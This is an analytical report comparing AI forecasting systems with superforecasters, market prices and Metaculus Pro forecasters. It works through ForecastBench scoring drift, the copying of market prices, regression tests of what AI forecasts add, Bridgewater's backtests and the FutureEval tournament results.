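Cassi was one point ahead of the superforecasters. The two sides answered different questions, so their errors should be roughly independent. On that assumption, the 95% range for the true gap is from about 4 points in the superforecasters' favour to about 6 in Cassi's. The best AI system gained about 2.4 points on the overall index in the year to October 2025, so the range is as wide as several years of progress at that rate.

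To show that the two are equal, the Institute would have to set in advance the largest gap it considers negligible, then show that the whole range falls within that limit. If the limit were one point in either direction, the market comparison would need more than 25 times as many resolved questions on both sides.

Testing more AI systems doesn't solve this, because they are all compared with the same human results. If the superforecasters were unlucky on their 57 market questions, every AI system looks better than it should, and the reverse is true if they were lucky.

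With so many entries, as one person in the survey described above put it, "eventually one will fall under this mark by chance." But luck probably doesn't fully explain Cassi's result, because Cassi had already tied for the best AI score in March, and its bot was fourth in the August table of the Metaculus Cup. De Neufville, who thought in 2025 that AI couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, wrote in August 2026 that it was close to human performance.

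### Thirty-nine people in July 2024

All the human forecasts in the comparison come from one nine-day exercise. Karger and colleagues recruited 39 superforecasters and assigned each 20 random questions from a set of 200. Dataset questions needed a separate probability for each of eight deadlines, so a typical assignment required nearly a hundred in total. About halfway through, the organisers let participants see each other's forecasts and reasons, discuss the questions and answer extra ones. Each question received at least three forecasts, and the average was eight.

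Ninety of the 200 questions came from markets and forecasting sites. Two years later, 33 of those still hadn't resolved, so the human score is little evidence of how well people forecast the longest-range questions.

A developer can avoid the difficulty adjustment by running a new system on the old questions. Alur and colleagues did this in the backtest described earlier, where their system scored 0.108 and the superforecasters 0.111. Both forecast the same questions, but backtesting brings back the risk of time leakage, and *AI forecasting in 2026* doesn't accept the result as conclusive evidence that any bot equals a superforecaster.

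Karger and colleagues reported a score of 0.096 for the superforecasters in the same exercise, rather than 0.111, because they gave the two question types equal weight. Counting every forecast equally turns their figures into 0.111. Weighting the question types equally improves the superforecasters' score because they did much better on market questions (0.074) than on dataset questions (0.118).

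### How the human score fell without a new forecast

On 9 April 2026 the leaderboard gave the superforecasters an index of 80.3 on market questions. By 10 August it was 75.6, although none of them had made a forecast since 2024. *The copier line* traces the fall to the last term in the adjustment formula, the average difficulty of all questions:

| Market questions | 9 April | 10 August |
|---|---|---|
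| Superforecasters' Brier score on their own questions | 0.0830 | 0.0830 |
| Market's Brier score on those questions | 0.1003 | 0.1003 |
| Difference | −0.0173 | −0.0173 |
| Average difficulty of all market questions | 0.0561 | 0.0769 |
| Superforecasters' adjusted Brier score | 0.0388 | 0.0596 |
| Published index | 80.3 | 75.6 |

As new questions resolved, the average difficulty rose by about 37%. The formula adds that average to everyone's score, so the superforecasters' index fell even though their advantage over the market stayed the same. The April figures are very slightly approximate because one more of the superforecasters' questions resolved in July.

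Cassi overtook them because a system it entered in May did better against the market than earlier AI systems had. The scoring change didn't cause this, because adding the same number to everyone's Brier score can't alter the ranking.

But the drift makes it misleading to compare scores from different dates. In April the best AI had a market index of 75.8, far below the superforecasters' index that month but slightly above their August index. On the August scale, the same performance would score about 71.8.

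It also changes how large a gap looks. In April, Good Judgment correctly calculated from the leaderboard that the best AI's error on market questions was about 50% larger than the superforecasters'. With the August average in the formula, the gap would be about 33% for the same two performances. The difference from the market's score, −0.0173 for the superforecasters and −0.0220 for Cassi, isn't affected by this drift and would be better to quote.

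### Was the human benchmark too weak or too strong?

The strongest criticism of the parity claim comes from Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services and so has an interest in the result. It reports that AI hasn't matched superforecasters in its client work, but it gives no figures and says the sample is small. Its objections to the benchmark are more useful because anyone can check them against the published design.

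*Not So Fast*, Good Judgment's reply to the July announcement, argues that the Institute is comparing constantly improving machines with people's results from two years ago. The age of those results doesn't by itself make the comparison unfair, since there is no reason to think superforecasters were unusually bad in 2024. But the results may understate what superforecasters could do today with AI tools that didn't exist then. The bigger problem is that the two sides answered different questions.

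Good Judgment also points out that the dataset questions were new to the superforecasters in 2024, while developers can now study the templates and tune their systems to them. This gives AI systems an advantage on dataset questions, but less of one on market questions, which don't follow fixed templates.

The forecasters had roughly half of the nine days to read each other's reasoning and talk, so the company's complaint that they worked "largely alone" is only partly right. Its April article said that they didn't work in teams at all. They still collaborated much less than in Good Judgment's usual process, in which 16 or more superforecasters work on each question, red teams challenge their reasoning, and forecasts change as news arrives. The company cites a randomised trial in which teams consistently beat individuals.

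It's hard to know how much better a full team would have done. Averaging eight forecasts already removes seven eighths of the variance from individual errors, and doubling the group to 16 removes only half of what is left, so just adding people would probably help only a little. More time for discussion could help more, especially if it corrected mistakes that several people shared.

The objection about updating does less to show that the benchmark is biased, because AI systems also submit one forecast per question. The benchmark doesn't measure how well either side revises its forecasts over several months, a skill that matters to Good Judgment's clients.

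But timing may have given AI a small advantage. A superforecaster who answered on the second day and never updated the forecast had older news than an AI system that ran just before the deadline. In *The copier line*'s data, market prices from the due date scored 0.0767 and prices from ten days earlier scored 0.0843. That gap of 0.0076 is larger than Cassi's lead over the superforecasters on market questions, which is 0.0047 in the same units. Most superforecasters' information was less than ten days old, so the effect would be smaller, but it could account for some of the lead.

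The opposite complaint, that one AI system faces the median of a crowd, is weaker for Cassi because it combines several models' forecasts. It would still be useful to compare AI with the best individual superforecaster, but the 2024 data don't allow a reliable comparison. The average participant answered only about a dozen of the 57 market questions that have since resolved, which is too few to distinguish skill from luck.

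These two complaints concern different standards. If Cassi matches the median forecast of about eight superforecasters, it is probably better than most of them individually. It could still lose to a larger team like those Good Judgment sells, and ForecastBench hasn't tested AI against one.

If people and AI systems answered the same questions at the same time in a new round, there would be no need to extrapolate. Good Judgment expects a new round to "merely reset the clock" if the Institute uses the same design. It would prefer a continuing contest in which people can update their forecasts and decision makers choose the topics. The first results will probably come mostly from dataset questions with short deadlines, where AI already appears to be ahead. Results from market questions will take longer, judging by the 2024 round.

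## Does the AI know anything the market price does not?

On ForecastBench's market questions, an AI system can get a respectable score by repeating the market price in its prompt, even if it has no information that traders lack. In its reply to the July announcement, Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. To measure what a system adds to the market price, researchers have to compare each of its forecasts with the price on the same question.

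### What a copied price scores

Call the AI's forecast *f*, the market price *m* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Expanding (*f* − *y*)² − (*m* − *y*)² shows that the AI's Brier score minus the market's is the average, over all the questions, of

(*f* − *m*)² − 2(*f* − *m*)(*y* − *m*)

A negative result means that the AI was more accurate. If the AI copies the price, *f* − *m* is zero and so is the result. Any departure from the price adds (*f* − *m*)² to the result, so the result is negative only if the AI's departures predict the market's errors, *y* − *m*, well enough to outweigh that addition.

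Suppose the price is 0.60, the AI's forecast is 0.80 and the true probability is 0.68. The AI is right that the price is too low, but its expected squared error is higher than the market's by 0.20² − 2 × 0.20 × 0.08 = 0.008. A forecast of 0.68 would have had an expected squared error 0.0064 lower than the market's. Any forecast between 0.60 and 0.76 beats the price on average, so the AI can overshoot the true probability by less than 0.08 and still do better than the market.

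Someone who had both numbers could do better than either. Moving 40% of the way from the price to the AI's forecast gives exactly 0.68. More generally, for forecast *f*, market price *m* and outcome *y*, let *A* be the average of (*f* − *m*)² and *B* the average of (*f* − *m*)(*y* − *m*). The AI alone beats the market only if *B* is more than half of *A*. But if *B* is positive, some blend of the two beats the market, and the best blend moves *B* ÷ *A* of the way from the price to the forecast. An AI can therefore lose to the price and still be worth consulting, like the tipsters whose picks improved the betting odds.

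### 527 entries against the market

*The copier line*, which the pseudonymous writer Dominus posted in August 2026, applies the score comparison to the 527 ForecastBench entries with at least 50 resolved market questions. After a correction that limits the false discovery rate to 5%, 442 entries were significantly less accurate than the market and none was significantly more accurate.

The details depend on which price counts as "the market". Forecasters see a ten-day-old price, the shown price, but the scoring formula uses the price on the due date. Dominus calculated what a forecaster would score by submitting each of these prices unchanged, and the results give the market leaderboard a useful scale:

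| Forecaster | Market index, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own models, without the shown price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the shown price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who submits the shown price | 70.9 |
| Anyone who submits the due-date price | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored no better than someone who had simply submitted the shown price.

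Dominus says the 442 entries did worse than the price in their prompts, but the significance test compared them with the due-date price, which was not in any prompt. Even an exact copy of the prompt price would do worse than the due-date price by about 0.0076, so some of the 442 may have been as accurate as the price they were given. A system with live web access could also have looked up the due-date price, gaining more than a point on the index without doing any forecasting.

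That trick can't explain the two best results, because both are leads over the due-date price:

| | Brier score minus the market's | 95% range | p-value, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cassi | −0.0220 | −0.0403 to −0.0055 | 0.004 |
| Superforecasters | −0.0173 | −0.0354 to −0.0016 | 0.017 |

Neither result remains statistically significant after correction for 527 tests. Dominus argues that the uncorrected figures are still worth reading because other people had singled out both forecasters before the analysis. This is convincing for the superforecasters, who have been the benchmark's human standard since 2024, but much less so for Cassi. The Forecasting Research Institute drew attention to Cassi's market score in July because it was so high, and many of the forecasts behind that score must also be in the August data. Any good luck in those forecasts would therefore improve Cassi's August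 result too.

By Dominus's count, 90 of the 527 entries were not clearly worse than the market. If all 90 had been only as accurate as the market and their errors were independent, at least one would have reached a p-value of 0.004 or lower by luck about 30% of the time. Cassi's forecasts may well contain information that the market price doesn't, and the questions that resolve after July will provide a cleaner test.

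ForecastBench's "market" prices include play-money prices from Manifold and crowd forecasts from Metaculus and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Beating them is therefore not the same as beating a busy market in which people risk real money.

### Does resembling the price mean copying it?

ForecastBench runs its own models twice on the same questions, once with the market price in the prompt and once without. Dominus compared 2,916 matched pairs from 30 runs. Adding the price improved the score in 29 of the runs, with a median gain of about 16 index points. That gain is far larger than the gap between the superforecasters and someone who copies the price. But the models scored below the price they were given, so their changes to it made the forecasts worse on balance.

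These pairs show that the price influences the models. Without them, it is hard to tell whether the price influenced a set of forecasts. Among 531 sets, 77 had a correlation above 0.95 with the market price, and nine of those were above 0.99. An anonymous entry called red-lizard was within half a percentage point of the price on 67% of its forecasts.

An AI forecast's closeness to the market price suggests copying but doesn't prove it. Half of the market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0 or 1, and almost any well-informed forecaster will land near the price on those. A good system may also read the same news as the traders and reach the same conclusion. Outside developers don't publish their prompts, so nobody else can see whether their systems used the price. A large distance from the price doesn't prove independence either, since a system could start from the price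 and adjust it badly.

The superforecasters also saw the market price. One wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." Another moved towards the crowd because it was more confident. The difference is that their adjustments, taken together, seem to have improved on the price.

### Measuring what the AI adds

A regression can estimate what the AI contributes even when it is less accurate than the market. It predicts outcomes from both forecasts, after converting each probability *p* to log-odds, ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)):

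log-odds of the event = *a* + *b* × log-odds of *m* + *c* × log-odds of *f*

The computer finds the values of *a*, *b* and *c* that best fit the questions with known outcomes. With *a* = 0, *b* = 0.65 and *c* = 0.35, a price of 0.60 and an AI forecast of 0.80 combine to about 0.68, as in the example above. Some other values have a simple meaning:

| Coefficients | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *a* = 0, *b* = 1, *c* = 0 | The price is well calibrated and the AI adds nothing |
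| *b* above 1, *c* = 0 | Prices are too close to 50%, but nobody needs the AI to correct them |
| *c* above 0 | Among questions with the same price, events happen more often when the AI's forecast is higher |
| *b* near 0, *c* near 1 | Anyone who has the AI's forecast can ignore the price |

The regression has an advantage over a simple comparison of scores because the coefficients *a* and *b* absorb simple biases in the price, such as the favourite-longshot bias, so the AI doesn't get credit for correcting them.

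Estimates of *c* become very uncertain when the AI's forecasts follow the price closely, because the data can't separate the contributions of two nearly identical numbers. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a June preprint signed by Vaticinus Research, shows how serious this weakness is. The group gives no individual names and states that it develops forecasting systems. It split ForecastBench's questions into random halves and ranked the models by *c* on each half. The two rankings had an average correlation of only 0.22, compared with 0.87 for rankings by Brier score.

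They therefore use a steadier measure, which is how much the average logarithmic score improves when the AI's forecast is added to a regression that uses only the price. An improvement of 0.09 is like raising the probability given to what happened from 0.60 to about 0.66, while an improvement of 0.001 would raise it to 0.6006.

Adding any forecast to a regression, even random numbers, slightly improves its fit to past data. With *N* questions, a useless forecast improves the fit by about 1/(2*N*) on average, or 0.002 for 250 questions. Vaticinus Research subtracted this amount, which removed about three quarters of the models' apparent contribution. Across 370,972 forecasts in 25 rounds from July 2024 to May 2026, the corrected contribution averaged 0.0012. It didn't rise as the models advanced from GPT-3.5 to the GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 families.

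In the July 2024 round, the market price had a Brier score of 0.069 and beat all 130 combinations of model and prompt. The best combination, GPT-4o with the price in its prompt, scored 0.100, and 14 of the top 15 had the price. Ranking the entries by their edge over the market would give the same order, because it subtracts the same number from every score. In 46 matched pairs, adding the price made the models' forecasts more accurate, but they still added almost no information beyond the price.

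This is strong evidence about models that answer ForecastBench's standard prompts, but weaker evidence about systems that do their own research, which most claims of parity concern. Outside developers' research systems averaged 0.0040, but the advantage almost disappears without their best round. An average over many systems could also hide one good one. Vaticinus Research suggests that research adds information and larger models don't, and rightly calls this a hypothesis. It develops forecasting systems, so it has an interest in the hypothesis being true.

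The preprint's comparison with people is much less reliable. The average for individual superforecasters was about 0.09, some 75 times the models' figure, but this estimate comes from 23 people in a single round. Each had answered about 28 market questions, which is very few for a regression with three coefficients. When the researchers compared both groups on the same 56 questions, the gap was 0.087, with a 95% range from 0.004 to 0.177.

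The age of the price probably exaggerates the gap as well. On those 56 questions, the preprint gives the market a Brier score of 0.131, while Dominus gives the due-date price 0.100 on nearly the same set, probably because the preprint used the shown price. The superforecasters could read up to ten days of news published after that price, and that period in July 2024 included the attempted assassination of Donald Trump. Some of what they seemed to add may have been news that traders already knew when the forecasts were due.

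Biases in the price may account for some of it too. When Vaticinus Research recalibrated the market's prices, the Brier score of those prices improved from 0.056 to 0.047. The recalibration required no knowledge of the events, and the improvement of 0.009 is about half the superforecasters' lead over the due-date price.

### Bridgewater's backtests

The most detailed evidence on a system that does its own research comes from the AIA Forecaster, which Alur and colleagues built at Bridgewater. It narrowly led the superforecasters in the backtest on ForecastBench's original questions, scoring 0.108 against their 0.111 (p = 0.15). On a later, 602-question version of the benchmark, the scores were 0.110 and 0.115 (p = 0.09).

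Those results rely on Platt scaling. Without it, the average of ten AI forecasts scored 0.114, slightly worse than the superforecasters. Alur and colleagues also tried scaling the superforecasters' forecasts, and the AI stayed ahead even at the setting that gave the superforecasters their best score. But the AI's lead depends on the amount of scaling. When the researchers fitted the scaling to a different set of questions, the AI scored 0.1104, almost the same as the unscaled superforecasters.

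To see how much the system relied on prices, the researchers ran it on ForecastBench's market questions with and without search, and with and without the price. The price alone scored 0.096.

| | Without the price | With the price |
|---|---|---|
| Without search | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| With search | 0.085 | 0.075 |

Without search, the model did worse than the market price, even when it was given that price. With search, it beat the price without being given it, and did better still when it was. The score of 0.075, the one comparable with the superforecasters' 0.074, comes from the version that was given the price.

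This table also helps explain why earlier researchers found that search made little difference. Their systems usually had the price, which already reflected much of the news. The best model in the original ForecastBench paper had the price and scored 0.109 on these questions, which is worse than it would have scored by repeating the price.

The result with search suggests that the system had information the price did not reflect, but the evidence has several weaknesses. The set contains only 76 questions, and even the superforecasters' larger lead over the price had a p-value of 0.07. The baseline seems to be the shown price, while the system could search for news up to the due date. Only 57 of the original market questions had resolved by August 2026, so at least 19 of the 76 can't have had a final outcome when the researchers scored them in 2025. The researchers may have scored those questions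 against later market prices instead.

Alur and colleagues then made a harder test from a popular prediction market. They took 322 markets on politics, economics and AI that resolved between 2 April and 23 May 2025, and left out sports and weather. Each market had been open for at least a week and had traded at least 5,000 contracts. The system forecast each one as of five dates, the last of them a day before it closed, which makes 1,610 forecasts:

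| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 model | 0.132 |
| AIA Forecaster | 0.126 |
| Market price | 0.111 |
| Blend of the AIA Forecaster and the price | 0.106 |

The market's lead over the AIA Forecaster has a p-value of 0.057. The evidence is probably weaker than that, because the researchers seem to have treated the 1,610 forecasts as independent, even though five forecasts of the same market share one outcome.

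According to the report's figures, the AI was closer to the outcome than the market on 77% of these questions, but its average score was worse. Overconfidence produces this pattern of many narrow wins and a few heavy losses, so the share of questions on which an AI beats the market is a very poor measure of its skill.

The best blend gave the AI a weight of 0.33 and the price 0.67. In the terms used earlier, *B* ÷ *A* is about a third, so the AI is less accurate than the price on its own, but its departures from the price contain useful information. The scores imply that the AI typically differed from the price by about 21 percentage points, so it was clearly not copying the market. They also imply that the best blend should score about 0.106, which it did.

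Alur and colleagues give a 95% range of 0.12 to 0.47 for the one-third weight. If they resampled forecasts instead of whole markets, that range is too narrow. In the extreme case, where all five forecasts of a market carry the same information, the correct range would be a little more than twice as wide and would include zero.

Leakage could also inflate the AI's weight, because the price didn't contain the leaked outcomes. A version of the system built on the model gpt-oss-120b scored 0.108, apparently beating the market. But 17% of its news searches had leaked later information, which affected 57% of the benchmark, and the researchers dismissed the result as "a mirage". They found far less leakage in the main system and showed that this leakage could hardly have changed the ForecastBench scores. However, the report gives no similar calculation for the blend, whose advantage over the price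 is only about 0.005.

On the ForecastBench market questions, the best blend of the AI's forecasts and the market price gave the AI a weight of 0.87 and did slightly worse on new questions than the AI alone. Alur and colleagues conclude that the price added nothing on these questions. But the AI's score in that comparison matches the score of the version with the price in its prompt. If the comparison used that version, the forecasts already took the price into account, and adding it again would probably do little.

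### Sixty-four live markets

Alur and colleagues also tested their system live. Each night from 15 to 21 August 2025, they ran it on 250 randomly chosen open markets, with the main prediction-market sites blocked. By 26 August, 64 of the markets had closed. The AI scored 0.100 on those and the market price scored 0.111.

The researchers acknowledge that 64 markets are too few to distinguish the AI's accuracy from the market's. In the markets that were still open, the AI's forecasts typically differed from the price by about 23 percentage points. If the differences were that large in the 64 markets, the standard error of the comparison would be about 0.02, nearly twice the AI's lead. A lead of this size would need roughly 800 independent markets to reach two standard errors. Markets that close within days are also unusual, so the result may not apply to slower questions.

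The live test clearly shows that search matters. Without it, the same system scored 0.361 on the closed markets, much worse than answering 50% every time. For the open markets, the researchers measured how close the forecasts came to the price, and search brought them closer. That is some evidence of better forecasting, but it can't show knowledge beyond the price, because a forecaster with such knowledge would sometimes have to move away from the price.

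### The Federal Reserve test

In July 2026 the Financial Times compared an AI system with the market and with superforecasters on the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. Good Judgment says the comparison was a backtest beginning in November 2024, with controls on the model's knowledge cutoff. The AI did as well as the market. Harford, a columnist at the newspaper, also reports that AI systems do no better or worse than the market on these decisions.

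The AI's written reasoning suggests why it matched the market. For the April 2026 meeting, it wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". A week before the September 2025 meeting, it wrote that it had started from Polymarket and the CME FedWatch Tool, which converts futures prices into probabilities of a rate change. An AI that starts from the market price and changes it little will match the market almost automatically. The newspaper concluded that the system couldn't yet identify where the market was wrong.

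Human forecasters may know things the market price does not. Good Judgment's *Monetary Policy Radar* quotes the Financial Times journalist Joel Suss, who found that superforecasters beat the futures market on Fed decisions in 2023 and 2024 and were doing so again in 2025. Good Judgment's *Alternative data* puts their advantage at 30% on average for 2024–2025. Before the September 2025 cut, the superforecasters put the probability of a cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI was below 90% for a time. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, futures prices shifted sharply towards an end to Fed rate rises, but the superforecasters hardly changed their forecasts and turned out to be right.

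These examples come from an interested party and cover few decisions. The Fed normally sets rates eight times a year, so the AI test can have covered only about 14 meetings. Suppose the market price implied a 92% chance of the most likely decision before each meeting, and that probability was correct. Someone who always gave that decision 100% would still have about a 31% chance of being right all 14 times, and would then appear to have beaten the market. The record since 2023 is longer and more persuasive, but the comparison over so few meetings is weak evidence either way.

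Good Judgment goes further, arguing that an AI anchored to market trackers will always move when the market moves. That is true of an AI that only copies the trackers, but not of AI systems in general. The Bridgewater system often departed from the market price by 20 points or more, though it didn't reliably do so in the right cases.

### With the price and without it

Using the market price is legitimate for anyone who wants the most accurate probability. The price is public, and a professional forecaster who ignored it would be doing the job badly. Using it is also fair in a contest with people who have the same price, or in a test of whether a system beats that price, because copying it gives no advantage in either case. BLF, for example, had the crowd's forecast in its prompt, so the only evidence that it knew anything more is its lead over the crowd, which was small and statistically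 insignificant.

If an AI earned its score by reading market prices, that score is weak evidence of how well it will forecast questions that have no market, such as whether a company's supplier will fail or whether a regulator will approve its product by June. Alur and colleagues make the same point about their own results, and caution that access to prices can hide large differences in ability.

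People who combine sources can also mistake the AI's forecast for an independent judgement when the AI has already used the market price. If both are at 60% because the AI took its number from the market, there is only one judgement, and the agreement is no reason to feel more confident.

A good test runs the same system twice on the same questions at the same time, once with the market price and once without it. The run without the price measures how well the system forecasts from other evidence. The run with the price measures whether the system can improve on it. Both runs should be compared with the market price at the moment of the forecast. A claim that a blend of the system's forecast and the price beats the market should rest on weights fixed on earlier questions and then applied to new ones.

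Testing a system without the market price is difficult because blocking Polymarket doesn't stop the system from reading news articles that quote Polymarket's odds. The financial press also constantly reports market expectations for interest rates. A developer can search the system's logs for such mentions and report results separately for questions where none appear.

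## How do AI systems fare in live contests with professional forecasters?

An organiser can make it harder for an AI to rely on market prices by asking questions that no market covers. Metaculus does this in FutureEval, its series of live tournaments between bots and Pro forecasters. *Comparing Forecasting Track Records for AI Benchmarking*, the 2024 Metaculus paper that sets out the method, describes emphasising questions that don't appear elsewhere, to reward independent reasoning.

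The Pros have finished ahead in all six seasons with a published comparison. In the second quarter of 2025 they led the best bots by 20 points a question. They led by 1.25 points in spring 2026 and by 0.26 in summer 2026, and either lead could easily be luck. But the results are too uncertain to show that the bots and the Pros are equal.

### The design of the contest

In spring 2026 Metaculus opened a new question to the bots every two hours, day and night, and closed it 90 minutes later, so answering by hand would have been impractical. Ten Pros also answered 100 of the questions. One was too ambiguous to resolve, leaving 99 for the comparison. They covered subjects including technology, economics, law and elections. One was whether Anthropic would be a designated supply chain risk on 1 May, which it was.

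Metaculus compares bots and Pros on the same questions and counts only the forecasts that stand when a question closes. It therefore doesn't need to adjust for difficulty. The Forecasting Research Institute does, because it compares today's AI systems with superforecasters' answers from 2024. Metaculus draws the Pros' questions at random from each week's bot questions, with some constraints on scheduling, so it can't favour subjects that suit people.

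The Pros forecast in a private tournament, so the bots can't copy them, and the Pros can't see the bots' forecasts either. A FutureEval bot could still look up the market price of a similar question if one were trading elsewhere.

Metaculus picks the bot team using questions the Pros don't answer, so it doesn't favour bots that were lucky on the shared ones. In spring, this rule kept Cassi, whose system leads on ForecastBench's market questions, off the team even though it came sixth in the whole tournament. The tenth-placed bot also missed out. Their replacements, laertes and nostreambot, both finished outside the top 20 on the Pros' questions.

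Metaculus then combines each team's forecasts into one per question. For a yes-or-no question, it takes the median of the members' probabilities. For a multiple-choice question, it takes the median for each option and rescales the medians to add up to 1. For a numeric question, such as the average price of petrol in April, each member submits a probability distribution and Metaculus averages them. If a bot misses a question, Metaculus combines the forecasts from the rest of its team.

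Metaculus published this method in 2024, before the first season's questions had all resolved, and has since changed one part, how it sets the size of the bot team. It originally chose the size that gave the most accurate combined forecast on the bot-only questions, and it reports that this produced a team of one bot in the fourth quarter of 2024. Since early 2025 it has used the top ten bots.

### What a head-to-head score means

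The head-to-head score is the peer score described earlier, with only two entrants. If the event happens, the bot team scores

100 × ln(bot team's probability ÷ Pro team's probability)

If the event doesn't happen, the formula uses the two teams' probabilities that it wouldn't happen. A score of zero means the forecasts were equally good, and a negative score means the Pros did better.

Metaculus gives an example in which the bots did better. The Pros gave a 78% chance that Elon Musk would attend the Super Bowl in 2025, and the bots gave 20%. The Pros gave too much weight to Musk's attendance in the two previous years and his association with Donald Trump. Musk didn't go, so the bots had given 80% to what happened and the Pros 22%. The bots therefore scored 100 × ln(0.80 ÷ 0.22), or about +129. They would have scored about −136 if Musk had gone.

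An average score of −20 means that the bots' probability for what actually happened was typically 18% lower than the Pros'. If the Pros gave it 60%, for example, the bots would have given it about 49%. At −1.25, they would have given it a little over 59%.

One badly wrong forecast can largely determine a bot's overall score. In 2024 a simple Metaculus bot gave an entry called "Rockstar" a 1% chance of winning a music award, while the median bot gave it 62%. "Rockstar" won, and the simple bot scored −383 on that question. At that point the simple bot ranked 40th among the bots but first in an interim comparison with the Pros, partly because the Pros hadn't answered the award question.

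### Six seasons of results

Wilson (2026), in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, reported the spring result in September, and the summer result followed on 1 December. The full series is:

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% range | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 113 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 122 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 100 |
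| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 | 93 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 99 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 | about 100 |

The summer range is an estimate based on the p-value of 0.935 that Wilson reports. The Pros' lead was statistically significant in Q3 2024, Q1 2025 and Q2 2025.

The bots probably didn't get worse over the first four seasons, though their results seem to show a decline. The ranges overlap so much that the true gap could have been 15 points in every season. The questions also changed. Both 2024 seasons had only yes-or-no questions, and Metaculus' *Q1 AI Benchmarking Results* describes how the next season added numeric and multiple-choice ones, which the bots handled badly. In Q2 2025 they scored −14.8 on yes-or-no questions alone, which is much closer to the 2024 results. The bot team's size also varied, from nine members in the first season, according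 to Metaculus' *Can AI Outpredict Humans*, to one in the second.

A simple bot running GPT-4o competed in all four of those seasons, so it is a rough benchmark. It came 4th of 55, then 17th of 44, 44th of 45 and 82nd of 96. Its prompt and news source changed slightly, but most of its fall in rank must be due to better competition. Metaculus suggests that the Pros had also been improving, since by then they had practised as a team for a year.

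The bots gained 18.8 points between Q2 2025 and spring 2026, which is far too large a jump to be luck. The gain is about four times its standard error, and the 95% range for the true gain runs from roughly 9 to 28 points. Easier question types did not cause the gain either. If the Q2 2025 questions had had the same mix of types as the spring 2026 questions, the bots would still have scored about −18.7 in Q2 2025.

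Better models account for some of the gain. Of the outside developers who answered Metaculus' spring survey, the ten with the best results all used GPT-5.2 or a later OpenAI model for the final forecast. Scaffolds also seem to matter more than they did. At least one of Metaculus' own bots had reached the top ten in every earlier season, but in spring the best of them came 18th. The near-tie therefore applies to teams of specialised systems, and someone who asks a chatbot for a probability shouldn't expect the same accuracy. In May 2026 Metaculus put the best simple bot about 16 points behind the Pros and, by extending the trend in a straight line, projected that such bots would catch up around June 2027.

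Between spring and summer the score rose by another 0.99 points, but a change at least that large would happen by chance 78% of the time. This rise isn't evidence that the bots are still gaining on the Pros or that they have stopped.

### Results by question type

The bots improved on every type of question:

| Question type | Q2 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | −14.8 | −2.5 |
| Multiple choice | −32.9 | −5.0 |
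| Numeric | −23.2 | +3.5 |

The spring comparison had only nine multiple-choice questions. If scores on them varied as much as scores did overall, the standard error is about 6 points, so the result of −5 could easily have been positive. The bots' lead on the 27 numeric questions is about one standard error. Metaculus advises readers not to put much weight on any of these differences, which is sound advice for judging which side is better at each type of question. The improvement of nearly 27 points on numeric questions since 2025 is harder to dismiss.

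One would expect a machine to do well on numeric questions, because a program can calculate a distribution from years of data and submit it directly, while a person has to draw one by dragging controls on a screen. Part of that advantage can be artificial, as explained below.

### Why nine Pros can beat every bot while the teams tie

Metaculus also ranks everyone as individuals on the shared questions:

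| Season | Pros in the top ten | Highest-placed bot |
|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | 10 | 11th |
| Spring 2026 | 9 | 10th |
| Summer 2026 | 6 | 5th |

The Pros look stronger in these rankings than in the team scores. In spring, nine of the ten Pros finished above all 173 bots, although the two teams were only 1.25 points apart.

Some of the difference arises because the rankings use total points, which penalises bots for missing questions. GreeneiBot2, the highest-placed bot, answered 94 of the 99 questions. Preseen-Chestnut answered only 71 and finished 15th, but its average of 23.2 points would have put it fifth. The 95% range for that average is 11 to 35, so it may just have been lucky on the questions it did answer.

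Pooling probably explains more. The top bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Combining forecasts cancels errors only if the forecasters make different ones. The Pros read each other's forecasts and comments while they work, so their errors overlap and taking the median of ten cancels less. The bots' developers build them separately, and the bots can't see one another's answers. Nine Pros finished above every bot, but those results aren't independent, because a good argument from one Pro may have improved all ten forecasts.

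Pooling more bots soon stops helping. In spring the team's score began to fall once it had more than ten members, and it levelled off at around 50. In summer Wilson found that teams of 30 or more did worse than the top ten, and that a team of all 274 bots, whose median mostly reflects the mediocre ones, scored −12.08.

In the spring data, a team of four bots had the highest score of more than twenty team sizes, but the differences between the small teams were well within the noise. The headline figure is more trustworthy because it uses a team of ten, the size Metaculus had already chosen.

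### How many questions would it take?

A test's power is the chance that it detects a true gap of a given size. Researchers usually aim for at least 80%, and the number of questions this takes is roughly

(2.8 × *s* ÷ *d*)²

where *d* is the true gap and *s* is the standard deviation of the scores from one question to the next. The 2.8 is the sum of two numbers. A result has to be 1.96 standard errors from zero to count as significant, and the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors beyond that for the test to succeed 80% of the time.

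The spring range extends 3.62 points on either side of the average, which implies a standard error of about 1.82. Multiplying by the square root of 99 gives a standard deviation of about 18 points per question. If the Pros' true lead is 1.25 points, detecting it with 80% power would take about 1,660 questions. Metaculus gives the Pros about 100 questions a season and runs three seasons a year, so the test would take five and a half years. Developers would have replaced every bot several times by then.

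With 99 questions, the spring test had only about a one-in-ten chance of detecting a true gap of 1.25 points. A nonsignificant result was therefore very likely even if a lead that small was real, so the test's p-value of 0.247 is weak evidence against one. For an 80% chance of detection, the true gap would have had to be about 5 points.

Even 1,660 questions may be too few, because the scores sometimes vary more than that estimate assumes. The summer figures imply a standard deviation of about 32 points, which would raise the number needed for the same test to more than 5,000. The summer score is closer to zero than the spring one, but it is a less precise estimate of the true gap.

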